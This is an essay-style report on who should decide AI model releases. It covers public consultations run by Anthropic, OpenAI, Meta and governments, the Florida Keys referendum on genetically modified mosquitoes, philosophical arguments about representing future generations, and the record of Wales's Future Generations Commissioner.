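In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had neither read nor talked about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had submitted nonsense. The exclusion made the exercise workable but left out many people who don't follow news about AI and may still be affected by it.

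The participants voted on one another's statements on a website called Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing rules. The participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of about 0.723, while one that 99% of one group but only half of the other agreed with scored about 0.5. A large group therefore could not simply outvote a smaller one. But the researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95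 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, and a different target would have produced different rules.

They then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, particularly disability. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one of the public's rules to train a model it released.

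The experiment therefore had some effect, but it concerned how a model should behave once it was available. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of statements that the moderators removed, including one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Deciding who should have access is part of a release decision. The moderators had a sensible reason to remove the statement, since training a model cannot determine who is given access to it, but the participants had nowhere else to submit it.

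OpenAI began by giving ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A firm that relied on a single online panel could therefore wrongly conclude that the public approved of a release, when the panel's views were temporary or more favourable to AI than the public's.

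In 2025 OpenAI collected opinions on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. An AI model given the Spec ranked the same answers, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) notes that this model had already been trained on human preference data, so the figure may overstate how well the written rules match what people want.

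OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted several, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. The researchers did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also expected to be less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

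Meta has consulted more people than either company. Its first full Community Forum, on bullying in virtual reality, involved over 6,000 people in 32 countries. In a second, in October 2023, more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that support for some proposals moved by as much as 20.5% after discussion, but writes only that the findings "can help plan for future work". Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 model in the same month as Broxmeyer's report, but the forum had discussed how chatbots should treat people and give advice, not whether Meta should publish weights.

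Meta held its latest published forum in November 2025, with Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle, Cohere and DoorDash as partners. The 503 participants came from India and the United States. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing material for balance. Participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve each final action. This is useful advice for designers, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* does not list any product that the six companies changed or delayed as a result.

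OpenAI came closest to consulting the public on a particular release in February 2025, when Altman polled users of the social network X about the company's next open project. They could choose a model about as capable as o3-mini, which would need a powerful chip, or the best model that would run on a phone. The larger model won narrowly. OpenAI then held events to ask developers what they wanted from its coming open-weight model, which became gpt-oss. Participants could influence what OpenAI released, but they were not given the option of opposing a release.

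### What governments have asked

The US government has asked the public whether developers should publish model weights at all. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, invited comments on the risks and benefits of powerful open models. Anyone could reply within about a month, and the agency received more than 300 comments from companies, academics, campaigners and private citizens. Its July report advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

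The agency genuinely consulted the public on an important question and publicly explained its conclusion. But it advised on policy for a whole class of models, and developers did not have to wait for its report before releasing one. Meta released Llama 3.1, then the most capable open-weight model, a week before the report appeared. Commenters were also self-selected, so counting their opinions would have shown little about what Americans thought.

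The European Union consulted more intensively on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024, and thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They published three drafts for comment, then the final version in July 2025, two months late. Hundreds of outsiders helped to write the code, but its safety chapter still requires the developer to decide before a release whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

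Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafters, including separate workshops. This access can be defended, because the drafters needed to know what the companies could do, and a code that no developer signed would have achieved little. Even so, Meta took part and then refused to sign, and the access shows how easily the best-resourced participants can dominate a consultation open to everyone.

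None of these exercises, by companies or governments, determined whether a particular model would be released. Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums reached level 1 on the scale proposed by Ovadya and colleagues, who suggest that a firm's release decisions might one day operate at level 2. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### When voters decided on a release

Voters in the Florida Keys voted on a particular release, of genetically modified mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec had engineered a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue and Zika, so that most of its offspring would die young. Oxitec planned to release males, which do not bite, to mate with wild females. The local mosquito control district wanted to try this in Key Haven, a small suburb of Key West, and in August 2016 the FDA found that the trial would have no significant effect on the environment.

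Many residents objected, and the district held two advisory votes on the day of the presidential election. About 65% of voters in Key Haven opposed the trial, while about 58% of voters in Monroe County, which includes all the Keys, supported it. The district's elected board respected both results by approving a trial in the county but outside Key Haven.

The trial took more than four years to begin. Responsibility for approving it passed from the FDA to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Oxitec replaced the strain with a newer one whose female offspring die while the males survive. The agency approved the new trial in 2020. The board then approved it by four votes to one, without holding another referendum as opponents had requested. Releases began in spring 2021 on three other islands. Oxitec reported that every female found to have inherited the gene died before adulthood, and that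 the gene disappeared from the wild within about three months.

The 2016 votes had qualities that no AI consultation has matched. People voted on a definite plan before it went ahead, and they could reject it. The board could ignore the results, but its members had to face the same voters at the next election. The result also depended on who could vote. A county-wide vote alone would have approved a trial in Key Haven, a suburb that did not want it, while a vote in Key Haven alone would have let about a thousand people block a trial that might have protected the whole county from disease. The all-affected principle supports including both groups but does not determine how much each vote should count.

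The board could satisfy both groups by moving the trial out of Key Haven, but a developer cannot keep published weights out of one community. Oxitec could also stop releasing mosquitoes and wait for the gene to die out, whereas copies of a model remain usable after the developer stops distributing it. An open-weight release would therefore need stronger support in a vote than the trial did, and it would be much harder to adjust for the people who voted no.

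The people who voted yes in 2016 had not heard of the mosquito strain that Oxitec released in 2021. They never approved it, though it may have been an improvement and they could have voted the board out in between. AI developers replace their models far more often than Oxitec replaced its mosquito. Permission to publish one model's weights should not cover its successor unless voters have agreed to a general rule and an independent body has checked that the successor meets it.

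### Why acceptance is not permission

Consultation may make a decision more acceptable to the public even if it doesn't change who has the power to decide. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts, and randomly varied whether each was attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and represent ordinary people. Participants' ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it.

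Removing a Facebook post matters much less than releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon, so the ranking may not carry over, but the importance of the outcome probably does. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) also found, across many experiments on government decisions, that whether people liked a decision was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it.

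Consulting a citizens' assembly can increase or reduce support for a decision. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Belgium to judge descriptions of how a government had made a policy. People reported more political support when the government had consulted an assembly and adopted its recommendations than when politicians had decided alone. When the government had consulted an assembly and rejected its recommendations, support was lower than when politicians had decided alone. The study covered governments, not AI firms, but a firm that plans to release its model whatever the public says may also be better off not consulting the public.

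Polls suggest that the public does not want firms to decide alone, but also does not much trust the government, the institution most likely to be given power over them. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, nearly nine in ten people thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Gallup found the same year that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests. But Pew Research Center found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

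Such polls are good evidence about what people want from a procedure, but they do not give any firm or agency the right to decide. A rise in approval after a firm consults a citizens' panel does not give the firm that right either. Some people may approve only because they think the panel could have stopped the release, as with the eminent panel that advises in secret. The people who approve may also bear little of the risk, and they cannot waive the objections of those who bear more, as the Key Haven vote illustrates.

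Acceptance still matters in practice. If most people reject a procedure, it may have a real fault, such as a biased panel, and a regulator that nobody trusts will struggle to get its rulings obeyed. But a company that measures success by acceptance has an incentive to improve the announcement before the procedure. In Meta's 2023 forum, a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and these majorities grew during the discussions. The participants may have changed their minds because they learned more, but a company has an obvious interest in an exercise that leaves people happier with its products.

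### Token consultation and the right to object

Some critics think company consultations are mainly for show. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) observes that big technology companies funded many projects on AI and democracy, and that such work can help "inoculate" AI research against the charge of being undemocratic. Cohen and Suzor point out that the company chooses the participants and the questions, and can leave out whatever threatens its business. They cite interviews with AI practitioners, who described quick consultations on narrow questions rather than early discussions of what to build.

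The charge is partly fair. No leading developer has asked a representative group of citizens whether it should release its next model, which is the obvious question for a company that wants to share its most important decision. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods, data and many of the weaknesses that critics now cite, and both changed some of their rules. OpenAI also described its grants as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation", according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. These projects were worthwhile as research on how to consult large numbers of people, but they would become a sham if a company cited them as evidence that the public had approved a release.

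A company could reduce the suspicion by giving up some control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes a council of experts and members of the public, independent of the company's leaders. The council might hold a seat on the company's board or have a contract with the company, but the proposal leaves open whether its decisions would be binding. A single seat would give the council information and a say in discussions, but the other directors could outvote it, which Arnstein gives as an example of placation.

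Cohen and Suzor think better consultation is not enough, because a discussion meant to reach consensus can hide disagreement, and people who did not take part have no way to reopen the matter. They want outsiders to be able to challenge a company's decisions without being invited, as the Saami Council did over Harvard's balloon flight.

A standing right to object to open-weight releases might require the developer of a highly capable model to announce its plan 60 days ahead and publish a summary of the model's safety tests. Anyone could submit a reasoned objection. An independent body would have to answer the serious ones in public and could extend the wait if the developer had no good reply. Similarly, a US federal agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a draft and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it does not. The 2024 consultation on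 open weights led to a report, not a rule, so nobody could have taken the agency that ran it to court for ignoring a comment.

A right to object also has weaknesses. Rivals could use it to delay a competitor, and well-funded groups would use it more than bus drivers would. The number of objections would be weak evidence of public opposition. When the US telecommunications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made it trivial to write a million different letters. The independent body would therefore have to judge an objection by its reasons and ignore how many people had sent it, which favours people who can afford a good lawyer. Public funding for some objectors would help, as Philadelphia's payments to its residents did.

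The right to object also lets people stop a bad release, but it does not give anyone a mandate to release a model. If nobody objects within 60 days, the most likely explanation is that few people read the notice. Permission would have to come from elsewhere, such as a legislature that had adopted a limit on risk after a citizens' assembly debated it. Objectors could then argue that a particular model exceeded the limit, a narrower claim that an independent body could test against evidence.

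## Can anyone speak for people who are not yet born?

Sixty days' notice of an open-weight release does not help someone who will be born in 2060, because the weights will have been in circulation for decades before that person can object. Anyone who objects on their behalf has to be alive now. This is proxy representation, which means speaking for people who cannot choose, instruct or dismiss their representative. It is unclear whether such a proxy can represent future people or only hold opinions about them.

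### May one generation bind another?

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind the next, a question he thought nobody had raised on either side of the Atlantic. He answered no, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and live off its produce without owning it. If a man could charge his land with debts that outlasted him, he could use up in advance what his successors would need to live on, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

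Jefferson thought the same held for a whole nation, and he worked out a time limit. According to a French mortality table, half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the people who had made a decision would be dead by then, he concluded that a nation could not validly take on a debt it could not repay within 19 years, and that every law and constitution expired at the same age. His number was not far off as a forecast. *Constitutions as Chains?* (Chatziathanasiou, 2017) notes that only half of constitutions last longer than 19 years.

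Jefferson argued that an expiry date is worth more to later people than the power to repeal laws they dislike, because factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and the people cannot simply assemble and vote. Published weights are worse than any law in this respect, because later people will have no power to withdraw them.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted that it could work. He argued that if ordinary laws lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over the renewal. The living also inherit improvements that the dead made, and owe something in return. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, serve the unborn as well as the living, and Madison thought that the United States had perhaps taken on its existing debt mainly for posterity's benefit. His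 test was whether a generation charges its successors more than it hands on to them. He still wanted Jefferson's principle kept in view, as a "salutary curb on the living generation".

An open-weight release could pass Madison's test if the model leads to cures that outweigh the harm it does, because later people would be better off overall. It would still fail Jefferson's test, because they could not undo the release.

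### Constituents who cannot choose or complain

An elected legislature acts for its citizens in a strong sense. When Congress passes a law, Americans have made that law through their representatives. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future* (2019), explain that this normally requires that the people represented can appoint their representatives or hold them to account, and that what the representatives do corresponds to those people's interests. Future people can neither appoint today's representatives nor hold them to account. A young child cannot appoint a guardian either, but may grow up and complain while the guardian is still alive to answer.

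A proxy might make up for this by knowing what future people will want. It is easy to predict that people in 2100 will need clean water and will not want to die in an engineered epidemic. But people today disagree about whether powerful models should be in everyone's hands or controlled by a few firms, and there is no reason to expect people in 2100 to agree with one another. Future people also outnumber the living, so giving each of them an equal vote might leave the living with hardly any say in their own affairs, as Zwarthoed (2018) points out in *Political Representation of Future Generations*.

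Another difficulty is that the decision affects which people will exist. If a couple conceive a month later than they otherwise would have, they have a different child. A widely used model changes where people work, whom they meet and when they start families, so within a century or two a release might have altered the identity of almost everyone alive. Suppose it leaves the people of 2200 in a permanently more dangerous world, but their lives are still worth living. None of them can say that the release made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit wrote the best-known account of it. It makes a proxy's job suspiciously easy because, as Zwarthoed notes, however the proxies vote, they will have spoken for the people who then come to exist.

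Many philosophers reject the conclusion that nobody has done anything wrong in such a case. An office can also partly avoid the problem by describing the people it protects instead of identifying them. A building inspector in an earthquake zone protects whoever will live in the flats in fifty years, and a proxy could similarly compare how well people alive in 2100 would fare under each option, whoever they turn out to be. That seems a good enough basis for a public office, though it means giving up the idea that the proxy acts for particular people who would otherwise have a grievance.

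The political theorist Ludvig Beckman doubts that democracy requires anyone to speak for the unborn. *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (Beckman 2025) argues that governing people takes actual authority over them, not just the power to impose burdens on them, and that one generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over a later one. On this view, a firm that publishes weights in 2027 does not govern people in 2090, even if the release burdens them. In an earlier article, *Power and future people's freedom* (2016), Beckman also denied that greenhouse gas emissions amount to domination of future people. If that is right, the principle of non-domination, which supports a bank customer in Nairobi against a foreign AI firm, may not protect the unborn, since a firm that has ceased to exist can no longer interfere with anyone at will.

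Beckman may well be right about governing, but people can wrong others without governing them. A company that buries leaking drums of poison wrongs whoever later drinks the water. Zwarthoed separates two reasons for representing future people. The democratic reason is that current decisions affect them, so they are owed a share of power. The other is that representation may help the living to treat them justly. This second reason is less vulnerable to Beckman's objection, but it supports representation only so far as representation helps. It does not require a seat in parliament if an advisory commission would protect future people as well, and it gives no reason to keep a commission that achieves nothing.

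### Trustees, ombudsmen and committees

Some theorists respond by loosening the idea of representation, and Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey describe three ways to do so. A court or other audience can accept someone as a representative, as the Philippine Supreme Court did in 1993 when it let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and later generations. A representative can share interests or commitments with people who never elected her, as a gay legislator may speak for gay people in other districts. An independent body with a narrow task can also act as the absent people probably would, as a jury is supposed to do for the public.

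The philosopher Anja Karnein raised doubts in 2016 that apply to all three. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report her warning that people may use future generations as a convenient cover for their own agenda, and may neglect what they owe to their contemporaries. Normally the people represented can protest against this, but future generations cannot. According to Zwarthoed, Karnein would still accept a surrogate who can show, through her characteristics or the positions she defends, that she suits the role. Someone alive today would have to judge whether the surrogate is suitable.

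*Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010) offers the most developed answer. Thompson thinks democracies suffer from "presentism", a bias in their laws towards people alive now. He thinks nobody can know enough about distant generations to look after their welfare in general. He therefore argues that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens can decide for themselves what they need. The less demanding version of this duty is to leave them at least as much capacity for collective decisions as present citizens have. Thompson adapts this from John Locke, who allowed people to take land for themselves if they left "enough, and as good" for others.

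A trustee of this kind doesn't need to know who will exist or what they will like. Karnein objects to the appeal to autonomy because respecting people's autonomy normally means deferring to their actual preferences, while a trustee has to use her own judgement instead. Later generations might prefer safety or wealth to a larger say in government. Thompson could fairly reply that people who have kept the capacity to decide can choose to use it sparingly.

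Thompson would prefer trustees to sit on a commission or in a citizens' assembly outside the legislature. This body could temporarily stop a measure that seriously damaged future democratic capacities, but an independent court would have to review the challenge. It could also require a "posterity impact statement", in which the government showed that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim at reasonable cost. Others have proposed giving trustees seats in parliament. Andrew Dobson suggested letting environmentalists elect some legislators on behalf of the future, while Kristian Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote, to fill perhaps 5% of the seats. Thompson objects that any number of seats is arbitrary, and that Dobson's version gives some citizens more voting power than others.

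An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints and reports on them, would have less power still. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, count this as an advantage because an official who cannot punish or compel anyone is easier for parliaments to accept and fits better with democratic legitimacy. They argue from ombudsmen in other fields that such an office can still make a political difference. That is plausible where an agency deals with the same ombudsman every year and can change its practice after a critical report. But a firm that ignores a report and publishes its model's weights cannot recall them later, even if it regrets the bad publicity.

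In *Political Institutions for the Future* (2016), Caney proposes making politicians answer for how they plan for the future, rather than appointing anyone to vote on its behalf. A new government would have to publish a manifesto on long-term problems. A parliamentary committee would examine every policy for its long-term effects, and the opposition would question the government's record on a regular "Visions for the Future" day. An independent council, with members chosen by professional associations, would report on long-term trends, and departments would measure their results over longer periods. The theory is that politicians will plan for anything they know they will be questioned about, because they dislike looking unprepared.

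Caney judges schemes for representing future people by whether they work, are morally acceptable, would last and could be adopted. One rival scheme would give charities and campaign groups a block of votes worth about 10% of the electorate. Caney asks who would choose the groups, why they should have 10%, and why they should be expected to be less short-sighted than other people. His own package avoids those problems but is aimed at governments. A private firm's release would come before its committee only if the law gave officials some part in the decision.

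### A vote, a delay or a demand for reasons

These proposals give a proxy very different amounts of power, so some may need a stronger mandate than others. Future people cannot authorise anyone, so any formal mandate has to come from the living, usually through a legislature.

Suppose a legislature gives a proxy for future people one of the seven seats on a board that approves open-weight releases. If the other six members split evenly, the proxy's vote decides whether the firm may release the weights. A legislature can lawfully create such a seat, just as it can create an independent central bank, and the proxy would have the authority of any other appointed official. But the proxy could not claim that future people had voted. Citizens who disliked the decision could not test whether it reflected what future people want, and future people could not remove the proxy for getting it wrong.

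A power to delay needs less justification because it leaves the decision with someone else. Under Ekeli's plan, representatives of future people could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election, giving voters time to notice the issue. Ekeli's *Constitutional Experiments* also proposes submajority rules, which give a minority of legislators a power that normally takes a majority. Two years would be very long for AI, since a leading firm may release several models in that time. Delay also gives its holder real power over patients who need the model now, so it would need a short time limit and review by a court or elected body. Even then, politicians may dislike it. Israel gave a commissioner power to delay legislation but abolished the office after one term, partly because it seemed to interfere too much with parliament.

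Of the powers a proxy for future people might have, demanding reasons requires the weakest mandate, because anyone may ask a firm a question and the law need only require an answer. The proxy can ask a good question without being right about what future people want. For an open-weight release, the demand has to come with a waiting period; otherwise the firm could publish the weights before giving its reasons.

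### Two proxies and one model

An example shows why the vote is so hard to justify. Suppose that in 2027 a firm proposes to publish the weights of a biology model. Researchers expect publication to bring a treatment for an inherited disease in 2030 instead of 2035, because many of the clinics and universities that would develop it cannot rely on a foreign company's servers. The disease kills 100,000 infants a year, so publication would save about 500,000 children, none of them born by 2027.

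The model might also help someone cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Outside evaluators put the chance that publication leads to this between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and cannot narrow it further. The expected loss is therefore between 100,000 and 1 million lives. It equals the 500,000 children saved if the chance is 1 in 200, which is within the evaluators' range.

Two proxies for future generations, Ruth and Daniel, read the same report. Both are honest, and neither has any tie to the firm. Ruth would refuse to publish the weights because people born in 2090 will have the treatment whether it arrives in 2030 or 2035, but they will have to live with the weights if the firm publishes them. If the evaluators have underestimated the danger, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Daniel would publish because the 500,000 children are future people too, and their deaths cannot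 be reversed either. He also thinks later generations will be better off if hospitals and universities everywhere can run such models than if they depend on a few companies.

Ruth and Daniel can't settle their argument by asking who cares more about the future, because they disagree about how to act on an uncertain probability, how to weigh children born soon against people born much later, and who should control a powerful technology. People who are not yet born can't say which of the two has understood them, as living clients could with their lawyers. Concern for the future may be enough to settle easier cases. If the evaluators had put the chance at 1 in 10, for example, Ruth and Daniel would probably both have refused.

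If a proxy has the deciding vote, whoever appoints the proxy therefore has power over the decision. The firm would choose Daniel and its critics would choose Ruth, and either side could get the decision it wanted without anyone lying. So Karnein's worry about hidden agendas applies even when the proxy is sincere. Appointing both would be more honest, since the public would hear the disagreement, but somebody else would have to break the tie.

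The example also leaves out the adults living with the disease in 2027. *Against future generations*, an article about climate law, argues that appeals to future generations obscure urgent duties to people alive today. Proxies for the future need not have that effect if they are one voice among several, but the risk is a good reason not to let them decide alone.

### Defending the chance to choose again

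A proxy might avoid the disagreement by defending only future people's ability to make their own choice later, rather than judging what would be best for them. This extends Thompson's trusteeship from the democratic process to the particular decision about a technology. It seems well suited to irreversible releases, which need a stronger justification because nobody can reopen the decision.

The narrower brief seems at first to favour Ruth, because the proxy no longer considers earlier cures, and people in 2040 could still publish weights the firm had kept private but could not withdraw published ones. The proxy could also use the test from Thompson's impact statements and ask whether the firm could achieve the same good in a less restrictive way, for instance by giving trusted hospitals their own secured copies. This question is useful, and the firm can answer it without anyone knowing what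 future people will want.

Daniel could reply, drawing on Jefferson, that a legal power to publish later means little if those who benefit from secrecy have become strong enough to block its use. Suppose the firm, or a government that shares its access, uses its exclusive model to gain lasting control over medicine, the economy and eventually elections. People in 2040 would have the right to publish the weights but no realistic chance of doing so. On this view, spreading the model now protects their ability to choose.

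So the narrower claim reduces the disagreement without removing it. Ruth and Daniel now have to compare two threats to later people's freedom of action, permanently entrenched control and copies that nobody can recall, rather than weigh dead infants against distant dangers. Part of that comparison is factual, and investigators can find out how many rivals have similar models, whether the law lets a legislature order publication, and whether defences against misuse are improving. The rest is a judgement about which kinds of freedom matter most.

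No proxy could preserve every choice for future generations. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible, and that demanding it is self-contradictory, because the living will always affect those who come later. Rose recommends "reflective paternalism", which accepts that influence and tries to exercise it thoughtfully. A school that teaches in one language leaves its pupils less able to use another, but nobody thinks this is a reason to teach no language at all. The proxy has to identify the choices that are important and hard to recover, and different proxies will identify somewhat different ones.

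Timing is also a problem, because a proxy who waits for proof that a model will limit later choices will usually be too late, while one who acts without proof could object to almost anything. Caney quotes David Collingridge on technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". This favours a short delay with a definite purpose, such as three months for evaluators to try to narrow the range of their estimates.

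The same brief would apply to bans. A proxy who defends later choice should oppose a permanent ban on publication and ask for one that expires unless the legislature renews it, much as Jefferson wanted for all laws. But this brief does not let her count the 500,000 children on either side, so someone with the authority to weigh their lives as well must make the final decision.

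## What has the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner been able to do?

Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, a public office charged with defending the interests of people not yet born. It is the best-known office of its kind, and there are now ten years of evidence about what such an office can achieve. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* makes the Commissioner "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". This is close to the narrow brief of protecting later people's power to choose, but the Act gives the Commissioner very few ways to stop anything.

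### What public bodies have to do

Under the Act's main duty, each listed public body must set and publish well-being objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, then take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals describe a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. The Commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) counts 55 bodies under the Act, including the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and the National Library.

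Almost any decision serves at least one of these goals, so the Act also sets out five "ways of working" that a body must take into account when making decisions. Suppose a health board wants to buy an AI model that drafts letters to patients.

| Way of working | What the body must consider | A question for the health board |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | How to balance present needs against later ones | What happens if the supplier doubles its price or withdraws the model in five years? |
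| Prevention | How to stop problems from arising or getting worse | Who would catch a dangerous mistake before the letter went out? |
| Integration | Effects on the other goals and on other public bodies | Does the model write Welsh as well as it writes English? |
| Collaboration | Whether working with others would help | Could all the health boards buy together and get better terms? |
| Involvement | How to include the people with an interest in the result | Have patients tried the letters, including patients who find reading hard? |

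A health board that considered all five questions carefully could still buy the model or turn it down, because the Act does not prescribe the answers.

### A recommendation, and how to decline it

The Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner for a single seven-year term, after consulting the Senedd. Sophie Howe was the first Commissioner, and Derek Walker will hold the post until 2030. The ministers also set the budget. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it was about £1.6 million a year, compared with public spending of almost £30 billion. The committee reviewed the Act's first decade in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). It thought ministerial control of the budget could threaten the office's independence and candour, and wanted the Senedd to take over appointments and funding.

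The Commissioner may advise public bodies, carry out research and publish a report on their progress before each Senedd election. The Commissioner's strongest power is to formally review, under section 20 of the Act, whether a body is taking proper account of its long-term effects. The body must supply any relevant information the Commissioner asks for, unless the law forbids it. The Commissioner then publishes a report, which may contain recommendations.

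Section 22 requires the body to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or decides to deal with the matter in another way. The body must publish a response whether or not it follows the recommendation. If it declines, the response must give its reasons and describe any alternative it has chosen.

For example, the Commissioner might recommend that a council replace the gas boilers in its schools within five years. The council could reply that it will insulate the buildings first because that saves more energy for the same money. The council itself judges whether its reason is good, and a court would probably step in only if the reason were irrational or the council gave none. Meta answers its Oversight Board's general recommendations in much the same way, but the Commissioner, unlike that board, makes no binding rulings.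 According to the Commissioner's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a review cannot overturn a specific decision a body has already made.

The duty in section 22 covers only recommendations from formal reviews, so a body can ignore the Commissioner's ordinary advice, or the recommendations in the report before each election, without breaching it.

Walker told the Senedd committee that his is the weakest type of commissioner in Wales, one that promotes rather than enforces. The Welsh Language Commissioner can set legal standards and check that public bodies meet them. Wales therefore protects Welsh speakers, who can vote and complain, more firmly than it protects future generations, who can't do either.

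### The motorway that Wales didn't build

Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road as its greatest success. The Welsh Government had planned about 14 miles of new motorway around Newport, costing roughly £1.4 billion. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland with several protected wildlife sites. Howe opposed the road at the public inquiry and published a report on how the money could improve public transport, walking and cycling. The inquiry inspector still recommended building the road.

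In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme. He wrote in his decision letter that the government's finances did not allow it, and that he would have refused it anyway because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Levels.

The Act probably did not cause this. Drakeford treated the cost as a sufficient reason by itself. His predecessor, Carwyn Jones, who was first minister until 2018, had kept promoting the road under the same law, and the government's lawyers had argued at the inquiry that the scheme was consistent with the Act.

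Howe may still have influenced the result. She gave the road's opponents an official ally and made it harder for ministers to describe the scheme as sustainable. A first minister who already had doubts could reject the road more comfortably after a statutory guardian of future generations had objected to it. But such influence depends on a sympathetic minister, and the Commissioner has no say in who becomes minister.

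The decision has not settled the matter permanently either. In October 2026, before a new announcement about the M4, the Commissioner (2026) warned ministers not to "take Wales backwards". The Commissioner was arguing for the choice that kept both options open. Later governments can still reconsider the road, with better forecasts of traffic and flooding, but nobody could have fully restored the wetland if Drakeford had approved the road.

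### A school closure goes to court

People outside government have tried to use the Act, mostly without success. In 2018 Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a secondary school in a former mining valley, and send its pupils to a new school many miles away. Campaigners applied for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. They argued that the council had breached its duties under the Act because losing the school would damage the valley's communities for years.

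In 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused to let the case go to a full hearing. She described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She held that it applied to a class of people rather than to individuals, and that judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. The school closed that summer.

A refusal of this kind carries little weight as a precedent, so another judge could disagree. Caer Smyth, of Cardiff University, told the Senedd committee that some duties in the Act seem clear enough for a court to enforce, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. Because these duties concern procedure, a claimant who proved that a council had never considered the long term could have its decision to close a school sent back, but the council could make the same decision again after considering the long term.

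Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. There is at least one partial exception: Wales247 reports that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, cited the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence. But the farm already had a licence and was asking an authority to think further ahead, which is much easier than forcing a council to keep a school open.

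The Welsh Government told the committee that it had deliberately given people no legally enforceable rights against public bodies. Ministers wanted better decisions rather than lawsuits, and several public bodies agreed that the threat of litigation would make them defensive. This argument may hold for councils, which deal with the Commissioner year after year, but it may be weaker for irreversible decisions.

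### Ten years of reviews and reports

Howe carried out two formal reviews. The first, *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021), examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services. The second, from 2022, examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, found it unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said merely threatening a review had sometimes made a body act. That claim is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

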